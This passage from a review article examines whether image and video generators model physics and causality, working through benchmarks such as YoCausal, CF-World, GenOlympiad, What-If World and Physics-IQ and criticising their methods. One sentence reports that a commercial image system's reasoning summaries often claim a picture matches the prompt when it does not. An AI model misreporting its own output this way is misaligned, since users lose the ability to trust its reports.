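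Nishi and colleagues trace the drift to small errors that do not cancel out. A slight wobble usually makes a smooth path longer. Suppose that half of the training paths are short and half are long. If errors turn a share a of the short paths into long ones and a share b of the long paths into short ones, then

share of long paths = ½ + ½(a − b).

With a = 20% and b = 5%, for example, 57.5% of the generated paths are long. Training does not correct this imbalance, because it penalises errors in the coordinates and not in the distribution of lengths.

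To test this explanation, Nishi and colleagues imitated a diffusion model's errors by replacing short pieces of the training sequences with similar pieces from other sequences and adding noise. Once they matched the overall size of the errors to a trained model's, the resulting distributions closely resembled those the trained models produced. The method also correctly predicted almost no drift for simple sine waves. Retraining with more of the underrepresented cases helped little and sometimes made the problem worse. Converting the data into coordinates in which the errors balance out worked much better.

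These results are consistent with Kang and colleagues' near-perfect scores within the training range, because each of that study's scenes had only one correct continuation and the models had no proportions to reproduce. Proportions matter when someone estimates a risk by counting crashes in generated futures. A real generator trained on the braking log might not reproduce even the log's misleading crash rates. Nishi and colleagues did not test video generators, but they found similar drift in several other kinds of generator on one of their tasks.

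### Surprise at footage played backwards

Researchers can also study a trained model without generating anything. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) adapts a method from developmental psychology that treats an infant's surprise at an impossible event as evidence of what the infant expects. For a video model, the measure of surprise is the denoising loss.

Xie and colleagues assembled four collections of real clips, 1,232 in total, showing everyday events, physics demonstrations, human actions and animals. Most clips were three seconds long. They made a reversed copy of each clip and added identical noise to both versions at ten levels. The model then denoised each version, with the original caption as its prompt. If the average loss was higher for the reversed version, the model had assigned the correct direction a higher likelihood. The Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the percentage of clips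 with a higher loss in reverse, averaged over the four collections. Random guessing would give 50%.

A reversed clip can look odd for reasons other than cause and effect, as when a car drives backwards along a motorway. The researchers therefore had a vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, separate clips with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, from clips without one. The Causality Cognition Index (CCI) is the difference between the two groups:

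CCI = RSI(causal clips) − RSI(non-causal clips).

Xie and colleagues tested 13 openly available models and asked people to pick out the reversed version of each clip. The table shows the results for people and for seven of the models.

| | RSI, all clips | RSI, causal | RSI, non-causal | CCI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
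| Wan2.2-A14B | 54.2% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 45.5% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 5.4 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |
| HunyuanVideo | 52.1% | 51.2% | 51.4% | −0.3 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 56.5% | 54.7% | 59.0% | −4.3 |
| AnimateDiff-SDXL | 41.2% | 38.9% | 44.0% | −5.1 |

Even the best model was 20 points behind people on the RSI, and seven of the 13 models scored below 50%. The CCI understates the human lead because people already do well on non-causal clips, which leaves them less room to do better on causal ones. Wan2.1-1.3B has a high CCI even though it favoured the reversed version more often than not in both groups of clips. Xie and colleagues advise against relying on a high CCI when the RSI is low.

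Scores far below 50% give reason to doubt the measure. HunyuanVideo scored 86.5% on human actions, better than people did, but only 25.8% on everyday events. A model that had learned nothing about the direction of time would score near 50%, so something else must make the reversed versions easier to clean up. One possible reason is how these models compress video. Many store the first frame alone and later frames in groups of four, so reversing a clip changes which frame is stored alone.

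The CCI also depends on the setup. When Xie and colleagues removed the captions for three of the models, HunyuanVideo's CCI fell from −0.3 to −3.0 and CogVideoX-5B's rose from 5.1 to 6.2. They call these changes negligible, but HunyuanVideo's drop is nearly a third of the human CCI.

### Do larger models understand more?

Xie and colleagues ranked the models overall by adding each model's rank on the RSI to its rank on the CCI. This ranking has a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.66 with the number of parameters, meaning that the larger model ranks higher in roughly five out of six pairs. The correlation is 0.46 with release date and 0.10 with the aesthetic quality of the models' videos. The latter is little better than chance, so the ranking does not just reflect how attractive the videos are. The ranking agrees fairly well (0.67) with the judgments of 40 people who compared generated videos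 for plausible cause and effect.

But the link with size is only an association, because larger models also tend to be newer and differ in their training data and design. Within one family, LTX-Video-2B beat LTX-Video-13B on both measures. The correlation with release date is also less certain than it looks, because Xie and colleagues date HunyuanVideo to November 2025, although the paper that introduced it is from 2024.

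Kang and colleagues deliberately varied model size and the amount of data, which gives better evidence about the effects of each. Increasing them clearly helped with new combinations of familiar objects, but not with speeds and sizes outside the training range. However, their models were very small by current standards, and the lamp experiments suggest that broad pretraining can produce gains that more clips of the same kind cannot.

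### What reversal does not test

In a footnote, Xie and colleagues set aside structural causal models and interventions to focus on cause and effect that people can observe, which limits what their index can establish. Reversing a clip changes the order of everything at once, rather than changing one cause and leaving the rest of the scene alone, so the test measures whether a model has learned the usual order of events.

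A model could learn the order of events perfectly and still get interventions wrong, as would a model that predicts rain from umbrellas. For example, it could rate it as very unlikely that fallen dominoes will stand up again, yet predict that a row with a gap will fall to the end. Wan2.2-A14B came first in Xie and colleagues' combined ranking, and its image-to-video version made this mistake.

### Reading physics inside the network

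As a network removes noise, it computes millions of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a physical quantity, such as a ball's speed, from these numbers. Researchers fit the probe on some clips and test it on others. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

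Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, applied probes to three image-to-video models: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated 200 clips each of a rolling ball, a collision and a thrown ball, varying the strength of gravity between throws. They then added noise to the clips and recorded the models' activations during one denoising pass. At moderate noise levels, probes on the activations around the ball predicted rolling speed with an R² of 0.98 in Wan and CogVideoX and 0.91 in Open-Sora. They predicted gravity with an R² of 0.92 in Wan, 0.90 in CogVideoX and 0.61 in Open-Sora, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the same kind of probe on the noisy input. No single frame shows the strength of gravity, so the models must have combined information from several frames.

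A probe may rely on the scene instead of the physics, so Kneifl and colleagues also tested their probes on scenes that differed in one respect. They kept each probe's formula and adjusted only its scale and offset, using ten clips from the new scene. Global probes, which average the activations over the whole picture, still worked when a soda can replaced the rolling ball, with a median R² of 0.773. The median R² was only 0.032 when a checkerboard replaced the wooden floor, 0.095 when the camera angle changed, and −0.006 when five balls collided instead of two.

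The collapse was due more to averaging than to the models. The floor fills most of the picture, so a new floor changes most of the activations being averaged. Probes that used only the activations around the ball kept a median R² of 0.88 in Wan and 0.89 in CogVideoX on the new floor. In Open-Sora the median fell to 0.03, even though that model had done fairly well on the original scene. A high score on familiar scenes therefore did not guarantee that a probe had found a stable representation of motion.

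Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general signal in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, using probes to classify clips as physically possible or impossible. Probes on the activations of a small Wan model were right 81.27% of the time on average, while a probe on the compressed video that enters the network did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that the network itself constructs the physical signal, and that video models encode more about physics than the videos they generate show.

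Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes that inference. At every step, a diffusion model uses its activations to estimate the finished clip. If a probe does better on the activations than on the estimate, that may only show that the information is easier to extract from the activations, not that the output lacks it. Ghorbani tested this on models that generate human movement. When the probes were equally well tuned, adding the activations to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01. The one exception was the rate at which jumping bodies fall, where the activations added about 0.08 in R² early in generation, but this gain later faded.

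Ghorbani also returned to the compressed video in Wan 2.1. After a fixed calculation measured the size of local changes from frame to frame, a simple probe could pick the impossible clip from a pair 78% of the time. The signal was already in the input, but in a form that a linear probe could not use. The same caution applies to gravity, since the path of a thrown ball is visible in the clip. Kneifl and colleagues' probes show that the network turns this information into a form that is easy to read.

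### From readable to used

A successful probe is evidence that a model's activations are associated with a physical quantity. To find out whether the model uses those activations to generate video, researchers have to change them and see whether the video changes.

Kneifl and colleagues did this for the direction of a rolling ball. They chose starting noise from which each model made the ball roll left, then pushed the activations towards the pattern that their probe had linked with rolling right. In all three models, this made the ball roll right in some videos, and it worked more often than a text prompt asking for that direction, which succeeded in 30% of cases with Wan and under 5% with the others. Pushing towards the leftward pattern never made a ball roll right. The models therefore use these activations to set the ball's direction. The researchers could not control speed, gravity or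 any other quantity this way, so for those the evidence is still only that a probe can read them.

Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of the network at a time during generation, then used their probes to judge whether the video had become less plausible. According to Kneifl and colleagues' summary of that study, the blocks where plausibility is easiest to read are not the ones that influence it most. One weakness of the method is that it relies on the probes and does not check the videos directly against physical laws.

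*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) traces some violations to the way attention encodes positions in a video, which can fix the motion too early in the denoising process. Adjusting that encoding with a single scaling factor made the generated videos follow physical laws better. If so small a change helps, at least some of the errors arise while the model is generating the motion, not because it never learned how things move. A model that represents every speed correctly must still apply the right law to get from one moment to the next, and Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes test only whether the speeds are represented.

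## Testing image generators with altered rules of nature

If someone asks an image generator for an ice cube after an hour in the sun, it will probably draw a puddle. It may have inferred that heat melts ice, or it may be reproducing pictures of melted ice from its training data. A correct picture of an ordinary scene is consistent with either explanation. To distinguish them, researchers can change a law of nature in the prompt so that inference and recall would produce different pictures.

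Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a test on this principle called CF-World (for "Counterfactual-World"). The title of their paper, *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, refers to Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that learns to expect food whenever the farmer arrives, and is wrong on the day the farmer comes to kill it.

### One scenario, three prompts

CF-World has 1,092 scenarios from physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology, each based on a principle taught in middle school. Every scenario has three prompts. In one of them, the prompts are as follows:

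- **Factual:** a bottle of water at room temperature. The picture should show liquid water.
- **Explicit:** the melting point of water is 100 °C, and the bottle is at room temperature. The prompt adds that the water is ice.
- **Implicit:** the melting point and the bottle are the same, but the prompt doesn't mention ice.

A model can follow the explicit prompt by drawing the ice, without considering the melting point. To follow the implicit prompt, it must deduce that room temperature is now below the melting point. A fall in scores from explicit to implicit prompts is therefore a better sign of failed deduction than a fall from factual to explicit prompts, which mainly reflects difficulty in drawing something unusual on request.

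Lei and colleagues describe this as a test of counterfactual reasoning, the top level of Pearl's hierarchy, but they use "counterfactual" only to mean "contrary to fact". The prompts don't describe a particular past case, so they are closer to intervention questions, although they change a law of nature instead of fixing a variable. The rest of the world is supposed to stay the same.

It is sometimes unclear what "the rest of the world" includes. If water melted at 100 °C, anyone standing next to the bottle would be frozen too. The vision-language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios, and five of the paper's authors rejected nearly two thirds of them, mostly because the visible result was ambiguous or the deduction was faulty. Some of the remaining scenarios are debatable. One prompt asks for a person wading in a swimming pool whose water has infinitely strong surface tension,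 and the expected picture shows the person walking on top of the water. An image of someone standing in the pool would violate the altered law but match the word "wading".

### The scores and how to read them

For each prompt, Gemini-3-Pro wrote questions about the picture. Questions about the expected result have a weight of 12 to 16, questions about whether the rest of the scene fits the rule have a weight of 7 to 9, and questions about image quality have a weight of 1 to 3. A judge model answered each question with a number from 0 to 1, and the picture's score is the weighted average of these numbers. The table gives the average scores for seven of the 14 models tested, with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge.

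| Model | Factual | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit ÷ explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 88% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 84% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 76% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 60% |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 62% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 61% |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 52% |

The first three are commercial systems, and anyone can download the other four. A second judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, gave Nano Banana Pro only 0.67 and 0.59 on the altered rules but ranked the models in much the same order.

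The scoring method itself causes part of the drop from factual to explicit scores. If a model's factual picture scores below 0.5, Lei and colleagues set its explicit and implicit scores for that scenario to zero, so that a model gets no credit for seeming to succeed with a scene it cannot draw normally. Suppose a model's pictures score 0.9 in three quarters of the scenarios and 0.3 in the rest, whichever prompt it receives. Its factual average is 0.75, but its explicit average is 0.675 because the scores of 0.3 are replaced with zeros, even though its pictures were just as accurate under the altered rule.

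If a model that fails the factual prompt would do no better on the explicit one, this rule can explain only part of the gap between the factual and explicit scores. Without the rule, each scenario set to zero would gain less than 0.5, while its factual picture fell short of a perfect score by more than 0.5. The explicit average could therefore rise by less than 1 minus the factual average. Nano Banana Pro's explicit average would rise from 0.76 to at most 0.83, and FLUX.2-dev's from 0.48 to at most 0.65, both still well below their factual scores.

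The judges also received different instructions for the two kinds of picture. For factual pictures, Gemini-3-Pro had to check whether the image generally captured the main idea. For pictures with altered rules, it was warned that models often draw normal objects instead, and Qwen3-VL was even told to look for flaws. Some of the fall in scores may reflect stricter marking.

Neither problem affects the comparison between explicit and implicit prompts, because both sets use the same instructions and are missing the same scenarios. Nano Banana Pro's score on implicit prompts, which require it to infer the result, is 88% of its score on explicit prompts. For FLUX.2-dev, the figure is 60%. So Nano Banana Pro, the best commercial system, usually infers the correct result when it is able to draw it.

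### BAGEL with and without written reasoning

BAGEL is a single model that generates both text and images. Its variant BAGEL-CoT (for "chain of thought") writes out its reasoning before it draws. With Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, this raised the implicit score from 0.15 to 0.26. The improvement was much larger than the variation caused by the starting noise. Over five runs judged by Qwen3-VL, the average rose from 0.172 to 0.285, with a standard deviation of at most 0.015.

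However, the explicit score rose by slightly more, from 0.29 to 0.42, even though those prompts give the answer away. The factual score also rose, from 0.73 to 0.82, which alone would keep some scenarios' scores from being set to zero. Writing things out seems to help BAGEL prepare a better description of any picture, and to give some extra help with deduction.

### Do memories of the real world get in the way?

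The original abstract of *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, from June 2026, attributed the failures to the models' heavy reliance on which things often appear together in the training data. The later abstract makes a weaker claim, that some results are consistent with a role for such learned expectations. The conclusion still describes the models as deeply entangled in these expectations. Three further experiments on the ten openly available models help test this explanation.

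In the rule experiment, Lei and colleagues used abstract symbols to reduce the visual difficulty. They wrote 198 prompts covering 33 rules, with one or two real versions of each rule and four or five altered ones, such as gravity that pulls left, right or up. Another experiment used no rules and compared 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together with pairs that often do. For the last experiment, the researchers went back to the explicit prompts and replaced the names of objects or attributes in the stated result with descriptions. In the water scenario, "ice" would become a description of a hard, transparent solid. Qwen3-VL judged the results of all three experiments.

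| Model | Real rules | Altered rules | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Result named | Result described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-image | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| BAGEL | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
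| Average of all ten | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The models did badly with both real and altered rules. If memories of the real world were the main obstacle, they should have done well with the real ones. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both and FLUX.2-dev lost only 0.01 with altered rules, which points to weak rule-following in general. Lei and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also write that rule scores collapse to 0.37 of their factual value. That figure comes from Janus-Pro-7B alone, which scored only 0.19 with real rules. The other nine models kept at least three quarters of their score. The real rules were tested with at most 66 prompts, so small differences between real-rule and altered-rule scores mean little.

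The other two experiments do show some influence of familiar combinations. Every model did worse on rare pairs, but the average score on them was still 0.85, so unusual combinations are usually not too hard to draw. Replacing names with descriptions helped all ten models, which would be unlikely if the wording made no difference. But the average gain was under 0.04, and a description may help only because it gives the model more information about what to draw. Lei and colleagues accept that names are not the main source of the failures.

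They also suggest that stronger knowledge of the real world can make altered worlds harder to draw, citing Qwen-Image. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, Qwen-Image beats FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts and loses to it on explicit ones. But with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, FLUX.2-dev is better at both. The commercial models score highest on both factual prompts and altered rules.

These experiments included no commercial models, so they do not explain why Nano Banana Pro loses points.

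### Reasoning before drawing

When a system draws ice in the bottle, a language model may have worked out the answer before any drawing began. *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separated the reasoning from the drawing in eight openly available models that generate both text and images. Its prompts never state what the picture should contain. In the arithmetic tasks, for instance, the prompt describes objects being added and taken away, and the picture must show the number left.

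The researchers compared three ways of producing the picture. In the first, the model drew directly from the prompt. In the second, it wrote out its reasoning and a refined prompt, then drew with the original prompt and all of this text as input. In the third, it drew from the refined prompt alone, without the original prompt or the reasoning. BAGEL's accuracy was 6.6% when it drew directly, 17.8% with all of the text and 62.6% with only the refined prompt. All eight models did best with only the refined prompt.

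BAGEL's text component had therefore produced the right answer in most cases, but its image component often failed to use it when other text was present. Yang and colleagues think that details of the intermediate steps interfere with image generation. Something similar could lower the explicit scores in CF-World, where each prompt combines a description of the picture with a law that can't be drawn. Testing the prompt "a bottle of ice at room temperature", without the law, would show how large this effect is.

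*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes three reasons for such failures: the model lacks a fact, cannot deduce the answer, or has the answer but fails to pass it to the part that generates the image. In the paper's experiments, written reasoning helped pass the answer to that part. The paper also explores self-training as a way to teach the model to do this without written reasoning.

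Outsiders cannot separate the components of most commercial systems in this way. Nano Banana Pro generates a reasoning trace along with each picture, but users see only a summary of it, according to *Banana100* (2026). Its score of 0.67 on implicit prompts therefore measures the whole system, and nobody outside Google can tell how much of the score is due to the image generator. The summary is also an unreliable check on the result, because it often contains confident claims that a picture matches the prompt when it does not.

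### Newer models and rewritten prompts

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more recent models on 801 deliberately difficult prompts. One category contains instructions that contradict common sense. In one of these, the red needle of a novelty compass points south, and the noon sun marks south, so the needle must point at the sun. The prompt states the result, as CF-World's explicit prompts do, but models tend to draw an ordinary compass, with the needle pointing away from the sun. Another prompt leaves part of the result to be deduced. It describes a football league in which the captain of the bottom team celebrates, and the model has to work out from the results of two matches which team came last.

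The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which a picture meets every requirement. In this category, Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8, Seedream 5.0 Pro 24.1, GPT-Image-2.5 23.0 and GPT-Image-2 14.0. Hu and colleagues kept only tasks that were hard for a panel of five models, so these scores do not show that image models have become worse since CF-World. GPT-Image-2 is at a disadvantage because it was on that panel and the other three were not. For image edits that require causal reasoning but involve no altered laws, *RS-Gen* (2026) reports accuracies of 66.7% for GPT-Image-2, 63.3% for Nano Banana Pro and 5.6% for BAGEL.

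Hu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the picture.

| Strict score of GPT-Image-2.5 | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Results that must be calculated | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Instructions against common sense | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Space and perspective | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| All nine categories | 14.9 | 33.0 |

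When the researchers ran the original prompts a second time, the common-sense category scored 18.4 instead of 23.0, so differences of about five points may be due to chance. The gain in calculated results was far larger, and for those tasks the image generator could often draw the answer once something else had worked it out. Rewriting the prompts did not help with space and perspective, where the generator still has to determine most of the geometry even when the description is correct.

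The language models did even better when they drew the pictures themselves by writing code. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4 on instructions that went against common sense and 40.5 overall, although its pictures were less attractive than those of GPT-Image-2.5.

Image generators can still fail when a prompt states the facts they need. In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 240 prompts that depended on unstated knowledge as direct visual instructions. The share of correct pictures rose from 27.1% to 40.8% overall, and from 13.2% to 26.3% for prompts that required reasoning. They caution that rewriting also changes how hard an instruction is to follow, so the gain does not come from the added knowledge alone.

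Someone who wants a single illustration doesn't need to care which part of the system did the reasoning. If a language model infers that the bottle contains ice, the generator only needs a learned association between those words and how ice in a bottle looks. The source of the reasoning matters when the result is hard to describe in words. A prompt can specify that a row of dominoes stops at the gap without specifying where every domino will be in each frame. An action-conditioned video model has to produce the consequences of each command itself, unless another program calculates them first. Anyone who uses an image generator without the language model that normally rewrites its prompts also loses whatever reasoning that model supplied.

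## Testing video generators by changing one cause at a time

Researchers can test a video generator by changing a single cause and checking whether the right effect follows. The ordinary laws of nature stay the same, whereas tests of image generators can alter them. In *VACT*, Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's Sora two prompts that differed in one word, so that either a stone or a feather was thrown into a swimming pool. Both videos showed an obvious splash, although a feather is too light to make one. CogVideoX and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha made the same mistake.

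Yang and colleagues think the models learned a shortcut, which is to add a splash whenever an object hits water. A Google search for videos of stones thrown into water returned about 180 million results, compared with 31 million for feathers. A model that always adds a splash would be right about most of the clips it trained on.

To repeat the experiment on a larger scale, Yang and colleagues had a language model identify the causes and effects in a scenario, write rules connecting them, and write prompts that set the causes to different values. A vision-language model then answered yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether there was a splash. The researchers tested ten generators on 60 sets of rules from 20 scenarios. They balanced the prompts so that each effect should appear half the time, so guessing would score 50%. The generators scored between 53% and 59%.

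Part of the problem was that the videos matched the causes in the prompt only 58% to 64% of the time. When Yang and colleagues instead worked out the correct effect from the causes visible in each video, the scores rose to between 70% and 76%. These higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the videos may not show each cause equally often. A generator that drew a heavy stone in 70% of its videos, whatever the prompt, and always added a splash would score 70%. Yang and colleagues suspected something similar, since the effects in the videos were very stable even though the causes were often wrong.

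These generators are from early 2025 or before, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the later tests, it is also hard to tell a missing cause from a missing effect.

### What single videos can show

Much of the evidence that video models are competent comes from tasks in which each video is judged on its own. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) argues that these models can solve visual problems they weren't trained to solve. The researchers prompt Google's Veo 3 with a task and examine the eight-second video it generates. They also compare Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier, to show how quickly performance is improving.

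The argument is about what is possible, so, as the paper points out, success by any sufficiently capable model is enough to support it, even if failures are frequent. Veo uses a language model to rewrite prompts. The researchers treat the two as one system and accept that the language model probably produced the solution for some tasks. As with Nano Banana Pro's pictures, a correct result does not show which part of the system solved the task.

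*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced a stricter test called Physics-IQ, which compares generated videos with recordings of 66 real experiments on solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, filmed from three angles. The generator receives a description and either the first three seconds of footage or only the last frame of it, and has to produce the next five seconds. A program measures whether movement occurs in the right places, at the right times and in the right amounts, and how far the pixels differ from the real ones. Two real runs never match exactly, so the researchers filmed every experiment twice and used the agreement between the two takes as the maximum score. They concluded that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone, but significant challenges remain.

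*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found problems with the test itself. Of its 198 reference videos, 69 had unclear prompts. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, when the brush was rotating and the platform was not. About 59 recordings contained movement unrelated to the effect under test, and a generator would lose points for not reproducing it. The original formula also pooled the measurements from all experiments before dividing by the ceiling, so some experiments counted for more than others.

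After correcting these problems, Rädsch and colleagues tested six image-to-video models, including Sora 2 and Grok Imagine. The old and new rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.46, so roughly a quarter of model pairs changed order. Small differences between models on the original test are therefore weak evidence about which one handles physics better.

Even a flawless comparison with one recording can't show whether a model has learned what causes a splash. A model that adds splashes only where they belong and a model that adds a splash to everything would both do well on the stone. They would differ only on the feather, so reversing a clip, as Xie and colleagues did, would not tell them apart.

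### Pairs of driving and robot videos

For *What-If World*, Cai and colleagues wrote 319 pairs of prompts about real scenes. The starting frames, taken just before an action begins, come from street recordings in nuScenes and robot-arm recordings in DROID. The two prompts in each pair describe the same camera and scene but differ in one physical variable, and neither mentions the result. In one pair, a van drives alongside the camera car at the same speed. The camera car accelerates aggressively in one prompt and brakes hard in the other, and the model must predict which vehicle ends up ahead.

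Three of the variables are the location, force and timing of the action. The other three concern the surroundings: surface friction, the material or weather, and obstacles. Oddly, the obstacle category also includes the mass of the object a robot handles.

A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each pair on four points by answering yes or no:

- **Adherence:** the videos show visibly different actions or conditions, as the prompts require.
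- **Physics:** the motion is the same before the change and diverges plausibly afterwards.
- **Environment:** the background and everything else unrelated to the change match.
- **Outcome:** the results differ in the right direction.

The judge also checked the first three points for each video separately. The table gives the percentage of passes. The overall score is the average of the four paired scores.

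| Model | Physics, single videos | Physics, pairs | Adherence, pairs | Outcome, pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 70.5 | 42.6 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 51.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 69.7 | 40.1 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 74.0 | 28.8 | 41.7 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Kling 3.0 | 65.5 | 23.8 | 34.8 | 21.0 | 38.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.2 | 18.8 | 25.1 | 14.7 | 32.9 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 58.6 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 32.4 |
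| Wan2.2-5B | 52.0 | 14.1 | 22.3 | 17.2 | 28.4 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 64.4 | 12.2 | 20.4 | 10.7 | 27.0 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 42.5 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 11.3 | 22.7 |

The four openly available models, Cosmos-Predict2, Wan, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, have an average overall score of 27.8%. A model that ignored the prompts and returned the same clean video twice would score almost as high, at 25%, because it would pass on environment but fail on adherence, physics and outcome. The outcome score is more informative, and it averages 13.5% for the four models.

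In the table, HunyuanVideo's physics score falls from 64.4% for single videos to 12.2% for pairs. This does not mean that its physics became worse, because the pair check tests whether the two videos diverge. If a prompt tells a car to brake and the car drives on at a steady speed, nothing in the video is physically impossible, so it can pass the single-video check. But if the car drives on in both videos, the pair fails because they don't diverge. Across all nine models, 90% of the pairs that failed on physics had essentially identical motion in both videos.

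Failures that nobody could find by checking the videos one at a time are rare in Cai and colleagues' data, although the paper stresses their danger. In 314 of the 2,871 pairs, both videos passed every individual check, and about 26 of those pairs (8.3%) had the wrong outcome. In nearly 99% of the 2,159 wrong outcomes the judge found, at least one video had a fault visible in that video alone, such as ignoring its instruction.

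A single-video test can therefore catch most of these errors if it checks whether the video follows the instruction as well as whether the physics is right. The remaining pairs, about 26, still matter to anyone who uses generated videos to choose between actions, because both videos look convincing even though the difference between them is wrong.

### Missing causes and missing effects

The two best models have outcome scores almost as high as their adherence scores. Grok Imagine scores 45.1% on outcome and 49.2% on adherence, and Veo 3.1 scores 44.8% and 48.0%. At first sight, these models seem to produce the right effect nearly every time they show the right cause, and their main problem is following the prompt. The gap is wider in other models, such as HunyuanVideo, whose outcome score is about half its adherence score.

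But the averages hide a difference between the variables. This table gives the mean scores of the nine models for each one.

| What changes | Adherence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the action | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Position of the action | 34.3 | 30.9 |
| Timing of the action | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Material or weather | 44.3 | 23.9 |
| Obstacles or mass | 35.9 | 15.5 |
| Surface friction | 41.4 | 14.2 |

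The outcome score is close to the adherence score when the action changes, but much lower when the surroundings change. For friction, it is only a third of the adherence score.

When the changed cause is an action, close scores for cause and effect are weak evidence of causal competence, because the two look nearly the same. A judge can tell that a car has accelerated hard only by seeing it move faster and close the gap to the car in front. With friction, the action is the same in both videos, and the model has to infer how the surface affects it. Kling 3.0 showed the required difference in road surface in 14 of 15 pairs but the right difference in outcome in only three. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the road is covered in snow, but the car stops in the same distance as on a dry road.

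Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond to what is visible in the starting frame, but this can only be part of the explanation. The models scored 75.4% on gentle and hard acceleration but 7.4% on an object's mass, which is invisible. Where a real frame contradicted a prompt about the surroundings, the researchers edited the frame, for example by adding snow or a traffic cone. Yet the average outcome score was only 18.1% for road weather and 23.7% for obstacles on the road. Another possible explanation is that models do best when the prompt more or less describes the motion, as "a maximum-effort rapid launch forward" does and "icy road" does not.

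Half of the wrong outcomes followed from an earlier fault, usually that the action never took place. In 59%, both videos ended the same way, and in about 10% the difference went in the wrong direction (the categories overlap). For example, a car told to brake behind a taxi ended up closer to it. In another pair, a robot arm's gripper should have closed around a marker in one video and in mid-air before reaching it in the other, but the arm picked up the marker in both.

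No model was reliable across related tasks. Grok Imagine got all 14 pairs right when the prompts specified gentle and hard acceleration, but none of 18 when they specified constant speed and braking. Each group contains only 14 to 30 pairs, with one video per prompt, so small differences mean little, but this gap is too large to be due to chance. A general grasp of speed and distance should have helped with both tasks.

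Cai and colleagues added the outcome to Grok Imagine's prompts to test whether models fail because they cannot predict it. The outcome score rose from 45.1% to 52.0%, and the overall score from 51.7% to 56.4%. The two sets of results do not cover exactly the same tests, so the true gain may differ slightly. Rewritten prompts brought a far larger gain in Hu and colleagues' image tests when the result had to be calculated. Grok therefore seems to struggle mainly with generating the motion, even when the prompt gives the outcome. But Grok also had little to gain, because its outcome score was already close to its adherence score. Adding outcomes to Kling's prompts about icy roads would better test whether a model fails because it cannot predict them.

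*Thinking in Video* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction and generation separately, checking whether generators could answer a question about a video scenario and whether they could continue the scenario with the right consequence. Open models produced plausible motion despite scoring near zero on the questions. Advanced closed systems did better, but their answers and videos still agreed only to a limited extent. When the videos had sound, the models stated the correct causal logic in words more reliably than they showed it.

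### Chains of events in a simulator

Real frames make a test relevant to driving and robotics, but nobody knows exactly what would have happened in those scenes under the other prompt. A simulator can compute that outcome. For CausalCascade, the test that includes the forked row of dominoes, Li and colleagues built 50 scenes containing 954 solid objects. In one, a small ball and a heavier one roll down a tilting seesaw, and the heavier one knocks over a row of dominoes. The falling dominoes never reach a large orange ball beyond the row, though a viewer might well expect them to.

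For each scene, the researchers drew a graph of the main events, with links showing which events lead directly to others. The graphs contain 267 events and 226 links. The researchers used them to derive 872 questions about the generated videos, covering whether events happen, whether one directly causes another, their order, the outcome, and whether objects stay consistent. The event score is the average over these five topics.

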